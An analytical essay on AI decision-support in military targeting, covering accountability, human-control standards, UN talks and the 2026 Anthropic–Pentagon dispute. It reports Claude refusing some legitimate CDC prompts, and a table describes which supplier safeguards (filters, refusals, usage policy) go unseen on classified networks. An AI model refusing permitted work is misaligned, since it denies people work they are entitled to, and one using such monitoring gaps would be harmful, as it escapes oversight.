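Trabucco and Larsen discuss four criteria proposed by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska: whether the software could make it harder to obey the law, is integral to military decisions, produces intelligence that people can act on directly, and contributes to harm on the battlefield. A program that lists suspected missile stores would probably meet all four, while one that schedules fuel deliveries to a training base would not. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog goes further and proposes reviewing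 "technologies of warfare" instead of only weapons.

Trabucco and Larsen reply that the tests armed forces run when they buy software could address many of these concerns, though they concede that legal compliance might get less scrutiny. These tests overlap with legal reviews but have a different purpose. Testers can measure how often a detector mistakes a crane for a launcher, while legal reviewers should also consider whether anyone may use that detector to choose targets in a port full of cranes.

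Software also changes after a review. A unit may lower the detection threshold, or a supplier may replace the language model. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on reviews of cyber weapons, which also change over time, for guidance on when a learning system needs a new review. A review that approved a scoring model without setting its permitted uses and cut-off would not have prevented the practices in Gaza that officers described.

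### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Several parties can be responsible for the same strike, on different grounds:

| Party | Possible grounds | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| State | Unlawful acts by its armed forces, for which it owes reparation | Victims often have no court that can hear their claim |
| Commander | War crimes they order or commit; failure to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates | Prosecutors must prove what the commander knew or should have known |
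| Approving officer | Their own part in an unlawful attack | The officer may not have had the decisive information |
| Developer | Knowingly helping to commit a crime; civil claims in some countries | Distance from the strike, secrecy, and legal protection for military contractors |

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Their makers cannot fully predict what they will do and their users cannot fully control them, so it seems unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Decision-support software differs because a person approves the strike, but everyone involved may still have a partial excuse. The developer did not pick the target, the officer did not know the data was wrong, and the commander relied on both of them.

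Defenders of existing law reply that it already assigns responsibility. Trabucco and Larsen write that an Israeli commander could not escape blame by citing a Gospel recommendation, because people at several levels authorised the target. The ICRC holds that people cannot transfer their legal responsibility to a machine. Woodcock and Dorsey, who are much more critical of the software, also think responsibility remains, though AI makes it harder to trace.

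The reply is convincing about who has the duty, but those who breach it may not be punished. Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, although gross failures can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She finds the failures at Minab so obvious that it would be hard to argue that those responsible had not at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians. That seems too quick a judgement of each individual, because the analyst who noticed the change did not approve the strike, and the officers who approved it may not have known about the school. The commanders who reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence have a weaker excuse, but even in their case, lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for this crime.

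Accountability for strikes was also limited before the current AI systems. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people over the 2015 attack on the medical facility in Afghanistan but prosecuted none of them, and it punished nobody for the 2021 strike in Kabul. AI could make it harder to hold people responsible because it adds more contributors and a model whose reasoning investigators cannot reconstruct.

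### Tracking and tracing

Two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed a test of control that does not depend on where a person stands in the loop. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the whole system, including its users, responds to the relevant moral reasons people have and to the facts that bear on them.
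- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Minab appears to fail the first condition and perhaps the second, even though an officer approved the strike. American officers had good reason to spare a school, but the targeting process could not respond to that reason because the analyst's note never reached the database. The analyst knew what the building was but had no authority over the strike, and the people with that authority may not have understood how unreliable their records were.

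Under the test, people can also have control without approving every action separately. A crew might keep control of an air-defence system that fires automatically if they understand it well, restrict it to incoming missiles over open sea, and stop using it when airliners are nearby.

Deciding which reasons are relevant is difficult. Suppose software faithfully applies a commander's policy of accepting 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. It responds to the commander's reasons, but most people would say it fails to respond to better ones. One must therefore decide whether the policy is defensible before deciding whether the system is under meaningful human control. This makes the test better for finding broken links between people and machines than for settling moral disagreements.

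### Dignity, mercy and someone to answer

The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It objects that AI targeting may treat people "en masse as objects to be processed". This argument from dignity implies that even a correctly identified fighter is wronged if nobody thinks about him as a person before killing him.

Soldiers rarely give careful attention to each person they kill. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it, and an officer who approves a person as a target after 20 seconds has barely considered them. Dignity is therefore a better argument for requiring careful human attention than for requiring only human approval. The argument is strongest against systems that score a whole population and weaker against software that looks for tanks.

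The argument from mercy starts with the law, which permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not require them to do so at every opportunity. George Orwell described seeing an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, because the man seemed to him a fellow creature. A programmer could write a rule to spare people who surrender, but would probably not have foreseen a case like this. Orwell's mercy also depended on seeing the man, and an officer who sees only a name, a score and a phone's location has little that might prompt mercy. But a desire for revenge can also influence people's decisions, which is why one of the Israeli officers said he preferred a statistical system to a grieving soldier.

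A third argument is that the bereaved deserve an explanation from a person who can be held to account. That person must have had a real chance to prevent the mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. If a force requires an officer to approve 1,000 targets a day and then punishes her because one was a clinic, it protects whoever set that pace.

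### When requiring a person costs lives

People make fatal mistakes too, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did despite correct data from their computer. Trabucco and Larsen point out that people, unlike software, get tired, and that they also make biased judgements and become overloaded in a crisis. Delay can also kill, because an interceptor that waits 60 seconds for approval may launch too late to stop a missile that will hit the port in 90 seconds. If tests showed that officers usually made a detector's results worse by overruling it, a rule requiring their approval could cause more civilian deaths than it prevented.

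The strength of this objection depends on what the person has to decide. Testers can find out whether an object really was a launcher, so they can compare the accuracy of people and software. There is no agreed way to determine whether five deaths are excessive, so a similar test could not show that software judges this better. A force might therefore let software do more of the identification once it has proved accurate under the same conditions, while people continue to judge proportionality.

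A rule can also require human approval to launch a strike but not to pause one. A person would have to approve the strike on the warehouse, but software could pause it automatically if it detected people getting off a bus outside. This would avoid delay when waiting for a human would endanger civilians. A pause could also let a launcher fire, so a commander would still have to limit when the software may intervene.

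### Approval without a decision

Human approval may make a strike look more careful than it was. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar distinguishes human control, such as the power to authorise or stop an attack, from the judgement needed to assess whether the attack is lawful. She does not object to software that displays information for people to assess. But she argues that when software produces a finished target profile, the operator lacks the context to judge it, and the approval gives the strike an "illusory" legitimacy.

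Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reach a similar conclusion from the reported Israeli systems. They argue that such software increasingly identifies, selects and nominates targets rather than merely helping people decide, and so may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter legally.

Villar's claim is too strong if it covers every target profile. An officer with time and access can recover the missing context, as the Israeli officer who spotted the list of exam students did. Villar also says these systems were adopted to win public acceptance, but the wish for speed would also explain their adoption. Her warning is still a good reason not to accept "a human approved it" as a full defence of a strike, and published review logs would be a better defence.

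### The call for a moratorium

In June 2026 Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups, called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as "the basis for targeting decisions". Human Rights Watch set out the proposal in a briefing for UN talks in Geneva. States would keep the moratorium until they had met several conditions:

- Systems that contribute to the use of force do not rely on unsuitable data or on data gathered in violation of human rights.
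- People keep meaningful control, with the speed and number of decisions kept within what they can mentally handle.
- People make deliberate, informed decisions, so that approval does not become automatic in practice.
- Systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states are open about their use and effects.

The legal case for a moratorium is that attackers must be able to anticipate the effects of their methods. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and so are testing it on the battlefield. A moratorium would require armed forces to show that a system is safe enough before using it to choose targets.

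The proposal has several weaknesses. "Basis" could mean that software alone led to the strike, or that it only flagged a truck that three human sources later confirmed. Returning to manual work would not remove the outdated records that contributed to Minab. Developers may never be able to fully explain a large model's output, so a strict reading could make the moratorium permanent. A government would also struggle to verify a rival's compliance, because the same computers can run both logistics and targeting software.

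Trabucco and Larsen share some of the concerns about opaque models and overloaded staff but recommend adoption with better training and testing. The disagreement is partly about what to do until that testing is complete. One compromise would be to pause only the uses in which errors are hardest to detect, such as scoring people as suspected fighters or having language models rank targets by importance. Software that warns of a nearby school could stay in use.

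## The rules states have written on human control

The rules governments have written for themselves are much looser than the moratorium Human Rights Watch wants. Most of them concern weapons that choose their own targets, which is a different problem from the one at Minab, where officers approved the target and cruise missiles flew to the coordinates in its file.

### The Pentagon's directive on weapons

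The best-known US rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this requirement concerns design, a weapon can comply fully even if the officer using it approves a strike in 20 seconds.

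The US Department of Defense's directive also exempts several things, including cyber capabilities and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven doesn't fire weapons, so on a plain reading the directive doesn't cover a program like it, even one that ranks 1,000 targets for people to approve, though it does cover a drone that can pick a target by itself. The cyber exemption would apply to ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned hacking agent, although its purpose is to "neutralize" targets.

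Even for weapons, the categories have gaps. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may then search for them one by one.

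Senior officials must approve both the development and fielding of more autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as supervised defences against incoming missiles. All the reviewers work for the department seeking the weapon. The 2023 revision added a flowchart for these decisions and a working group to help programmes through the approval process, but according to Breaking Defense, it imposed no major new limits.

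According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had left the standard vague on purpose because the right amount of judgement depends on the setting. That is reasonable up to a point, since an incoming missile leaves less time to decide than a planned strike. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the Pentagon kept the 2012 phrase without clarifying it. Because the standard sets no minimum level of judgement, it is very hard to breach.

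### Two memorandums in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and for a yearly review of the directive. The administration had not published the update by late September, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reportedly weakened safety clauses in UN talks on controlling AI weapons") (谭, 2026). A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, so legislators may learn of a new version before the public does.

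Just Security wants the update to cover AI that acts before anyone fires a weapon, such as agents that plan an operation and carry out parts of it. For strikes like the one on Minab, this would be the most useful change. If the directive covered software that nominates targets, Maven would need the kind of testing that weapons get, and testers could check how it handles outdated records. The memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, doesn't promise this change. It leaves accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of giving it to outside regulators.

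Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, which started the Agent Network, covers decision support. It binds the whole department, but its deadlines and progress reports are meant to speed up AI adoption. Hegseth argued in it that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems. A staff that followed the memorandum closely would have got Maven sooner, but would have had no new reason to doubt an old entry.

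### British, NATO and Chinese policy

Other governments use different words, and some of their texts reach beyond weapons:

| Text | What it asks of people | Does it cover decision support? | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | No | The Pentagon | Senior Pentagon officials, for some weapons |
| British AI policy (2022) and its internal directive, JSP 936 (2024) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets | The 2022 phrase does not; the 2024 directive covers all defence AI | The Ministry of Defence | Officers whom the ministry makes responsible for AI |
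| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | Human responsibility, and the ability to switch a system off | Yes | Nobody legally; members made a political commitment | Mainly each member |
| Chinese papers for UN talks (2018 to 2022) | Human control of weapons | Mostly no | Nobody; they state a position | Nobody outside China |

Britain's phrase is broad. Under the 2022 policy, human involvement may mean supervising a weapon in real time or only setting its limits beforehand. China has called for a ban, but only on weapons that meet several conditions together, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it attacks indiscriminately. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, and the ban would not cover an autonomous drone with a working off-switch.

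The NATO principles come closest to addressing the failure at Minab, because they call for people to be able to understand and trace how an AI application reached its output. But the principles cover AI applications, and the error about the school was in an ordinary database.

None of these phrases specifies how a lieutenant should handle a queue of forty targets. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the formulas that Australia's partners use and ends with five draft procedures for units, because formal doctrine does not yet include any.

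### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In early 2013 the British government assured Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. That April the campaign group Article 36 replied with a paper asking Britain to commit to "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. The group included the word "meaningful" to exclude token control.

The group reasoned from two extremes. At one, a machine uses force with no human control, which hardly anyone accepts. At the other, a person presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, and so is not really in control either. An acceptable arrangement has to be better than both, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 later listed what it would need: technology that behaves predictably, accurate information for the user, a chance to judge and intervene in time, and someone who is accountable.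 Campaigners coined the phrase for a debate about robots, but the second extreme also fits a hurried officer with a ranked list rather well.

Some governments reject "meaningful human control" as too vague to be a legal test. The United States also argued, in a paper for the 2018 UN talks, that control and judgement are different things. An operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement if he approved the system's recommended strikes by reflex. A homing missile leaves its crew with less control after launch, but it may be more likely to hit what the commander intended. This is a good argument, and it describes the danger of decision-support software better than most official texts do. It also makes the scope of Directive 3000.09 look odd, because the directive requires weapons to be designed to allow for human judgement but exempts the software that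 recommends strikes.

Russia accepts the principle of human control but does not accept an outside standard for it. A Russian delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states should decide the "forms and methods" of control for themselves, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to bring benefits under the law of armed conflict. But if each state defines control for itself, other states cannot show that its control is insufficient.

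### The text agreed in September 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a result.

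From 2024 to 2026 the group spent 30 days in formal meetings on a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. In September 2025 delegates were still arguing over the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

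The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The quoted phrase might cover a targeting program on one computer connected to a launcher somewhere else. But a single click of approval counts as intervention, so Maven would fall outside the definition, no matter how little the person who clicked had read. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, asks what such a text would mean for civilians in wars fought with algorithms. It would offer little direct protection to those whom armed forces target with decision-support software.

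The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed to it. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". The report describes the weapons it covers, affirms that the law of armed conflict applies to them, and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance. It also requires that people be able to understand how a system will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

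A good deal had disappeared by then. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to:

- the design and development of the weapons;
- ethical considerations;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
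- international law other than the law of armed conflict, which leaves out human rights law.

According to a Washington Post report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), diplomats from the United States and Russia also removed a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. The Post relied on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. In 谭's summary, the changes came on the last day, in a closed session with the UN's cameras off and civil-society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and small delegations could not keep up. Austria's delegate similarly complained at the preparatory meeting of deleted paragraphs and fundamental changes that "a few delegations" had brought at the last minute.

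The deleted review clause was the part of the draft most relevant to decision support. American staff had reviewed the school several times, so a duty to review would probably not have saved it on its own. But the clause would have given lawyers and allies a reason to ask who reviewed a target and for how long.

Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Delegates who referred to the final text spoke of "control and human judgment", which, read strictly, leaves open whether software could exercise the control. Human Rights Watch itself takes the report to require human control. Türkiye's delegate gave a narrower reading, saying that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use, according to a United Nations transcript.

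### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The treaty's members met for their review conference in Geneva from November 16, 2026, to decide what should happen next. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters at the midpoint of the conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the main proposal shrank over the week. He sides with the states that want a treaty, but the successive wordings speak for themselves:

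| When | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
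| Final decision, Saturday morning | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Delegates told one another in the corridors that the Russian team had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" were gone from the text. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition.

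The decision doesn't rule out a binding treaty. In 2002 the same convention's members agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. Unlike the current decision, however, that mandate used the word "negotiate", and no major power was determined to prevent a result. This time, either the United States or Russia can veto any step towards binding rules, and the text doesn't specify the instrument's content or legal status.

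Løvold concludes that states which want a treaty will have to write it elsewhere. States did this with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, neither of which the United States, Russia or China joined. Supporters argue that the bans made the weapons harder to defend in public, even for governments that did not join. A ban might have less of this effect on software, because software leaves no fragments for inspectors to photograph.

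A new treaty would also need a different definition to cover decision support. At the end of the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, referred to autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle". Campaigners increasingly treat autonomous weapons and decision support as one subject, but states have not done so in the text they have agreed. The International Committee of the Red Cross still uses Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control". In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), published during the conference, it warned states to act now to preserve such control over the use of force.

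### Wider pledges with less force

The UN General Assembly cannot bind states on this subject, but its votes show their positions. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four, and a year later it adopted a second by 166 to three. Russia voted against both. In 2025, more than 150 states supported a third resolution, and the United States joined Russia in opposing it.

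A separate resolution, passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to two, covers military AI other than autonomous weapons, including decision support. It led to reports and discussions, including the Geneva talks of June 2026 for which Human Rights Watch wrote its moratorium proposal, but it placed no limits on any system.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also cover all military uses of AI. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments, not including China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" that asks for appropriate human involvement in the use of military AI. By the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, governments had come to depend more on the software, but only 35 of the 85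 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. It explicitly covers decision-support systems, and it asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI to reduce the risk of automation bias. No other text with as many signatories deals so directly with the officer reviewing a target list. But it is voluntary, and nobody inspects the training. If officers did rely too much on Maven before the Minab strike, as leaks from the Pentagon inquiry suggest, the United States had not met its own standard.

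### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. The United States stated in its 2022 nuclear policy review that a person would stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima on November 16, 2024, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said this together, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

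The American policy of 2022 covers "informing" the decision, so it extends to the people who interpret warnings and prepare options, while the statement from Lima mentions only the decision. This difference matters when software supports the decision. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. If software had passed the warning straight to the Soviet leadership, people would still have made the decision, but they would have had only minutes and a false report to work from. The first version of the US-led Political Declaration included a pledge like the American one of 2022, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 left it out.

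Neither pledge has a means of verification. An inspector can count missiles but cannot easily tell whether a general or a language model wrote the options given to a president. Such a commitment may still help in a crisis, because each side has told the other that a human would decide whether to launch.

According to the American account, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, including those that don't concern nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement on CNBC on November 20. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him more fully. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the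 technology makes, and then that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second wording might exclude a single strike on a truck, which the first would cover.

Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement on military decisions. The Chinese account did say the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broader phrase with no particular military meaning. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Both governments could keep to it without changing anything, because both already say people make their military decisions. The understanding is also much weaker evidence of a shared commitment than the Lima statement, which both sides put in writing.

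### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports, until 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed. It also declares it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This puts part of the nuclear pledge into law, though as a statement of policy rather than a prohibition.

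The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, a stronger proposal from 2023, would have denied funding for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control", a phrase American diplomats reject in Geneva. It did not become law. In March 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch a nuclear weapon, or to kill with autonomous weapons unless a person authorises it. The bill would have permitted the strike on Minab, because an officer authorised it.

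The letter to Congress that Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised in 2026 comes closer to addressing the problem, because it calls for whoever approves a strike to have enough time and information. Legislators would have to turn that into a duty an inspector can check, for example by barring planned strikes based on expired target entries and requiring a senior officer to sign for each exception. Such a law would not need to define AI or autonomy, and it would have applied to the file on the school.

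## Limits set by AI companies

Congress has put few limits on military AI, but some of the companies that supply the technology have set their own. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its language model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. By then, Claude was the language model inside the Maven Smart System.

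### What a supplier can see and stop

Suppose a unit breaks its contract by connecting a language model to an armed drone, which then picks targets and fires without asking anyone. The model's maker has several ways to forbid or prevent this. On a classified network, most of them would not alert the company:

| Limit | What it does | What it can miss on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms and usage policy | Forbid certain uses | Any breach that the customer or contractor does not report |
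| Trained refusals | Make the model decline certain requests wherever it runs | A forbidden purpose that the prompt does not reveal |
| Filters | Score or block prompts and answers | Everything, if the supplier can neither read the scores nor block anything |
| Staff with security clearance | Look at how the customer has set up the system | Whatever the customer does not show them |
| Withdrawal of service | Ends access, or the supply of new versions | It detects nothing, and a copy already delivered may keep working |

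Government users have their own versions of Claude, called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its usage policy through the software. In the commercial version, filters can detect a harmful request in real time and sometimes block it. In Claude Gov, a filter only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. The company also cannot alter or shut down a model already running on military systems. It could refuse to supply the next version, but a drone would keep using the old one.

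Trained refusals work on a classified network because they are part of the model. But the model has only the information it is given, and a request from a drone's software to check an image for a launcher looks the same as an analyst's. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

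Contractors make it even harder for a supplier to know how its software is used. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. The Pentagon still cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software. Asking questions may therefore make a supplier look unreliable, even though it cannot otherwise know whether the customer is keeping to its terms.

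### Two limits and a demand for all lawful uses

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, which already included both restrictions. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop the last two. By January its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

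Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. He wrote that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on the grounds of rights. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A record of a phone near a church on Sundays reveals little by itself. An analyst could combine it with the owner's searches and contacts, but only for a few people, whereas AI could do it for millions. Since some of this surveillance is legal, a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

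The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The dispute was therefore more about who would decide what the Pentagon may do than about what it planned to do.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he might label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from Pentagon contracts, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He refused on February 26, and the government then took several steps:

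- Trump's order of February 27 gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Claude.
- About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
- On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.
- Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

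Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argued that the law let Hegseth restrict contractors only in their work for the Pentagon. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported his wider ban.

### Who should decide what is lawful

The government argues mainly on democratic grounds that voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses a company's executives. If every supplier added its own rules, the military would have to fight under terms that varied by program. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the more practical argument that a vital supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank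 that backed the government in court.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is right, a commander under missile attack might have had to wait for the company to respond. Anthropic's head of policy testified that the company never sought a role in approving operations and had offered contract language disclaiming any veto. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company's two limits concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belong to the military.

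The democratic argument is convincing against a company that wants a say in individual strikes, but weaker against a restriction that both sides can read before they sign, because the Pentagon can buy from another company. "All lawful uses" also gives elected legislators less control than the phrase suggests, because the Pentagon writes its own directive on autonomous weapons and can revise it without a vote in Congress. Legislators could settle both questions by passing a law on each, which would give companies much less reason to write their own rules.

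### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws. The courts reached opposite results:

| Question | District court in California, August 27, 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the law cover? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use |
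| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No; it had openly insisted on contract terms | Yes; its motive did not matter |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish the company for its criticism | Because the company refused a contract term |
| Was it unlawful to give no advance notice? | Yes | No; the need for speed allowed notice afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

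The rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on motive. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. On motive, it relied on the order of events, reasoning that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025 and acted only when the talks failed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage.

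That sequence is good evidence of why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Rita Lin, the California judge, noted that Michael had written the Pentagon's risk assessment while he was negotiating with the company, although the department's rules assign that job to its under secretary for intelligence. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new model Mythos. Both the email and the agency's reported use of Mythos are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

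In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Anthropic cannot change a model that is already running, but the majority replied that the Pentagon will need new versions, which Anthropic also shapes. Under this reading, trained refusals, which still work on a classified network, help make the company that trained them a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered only deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

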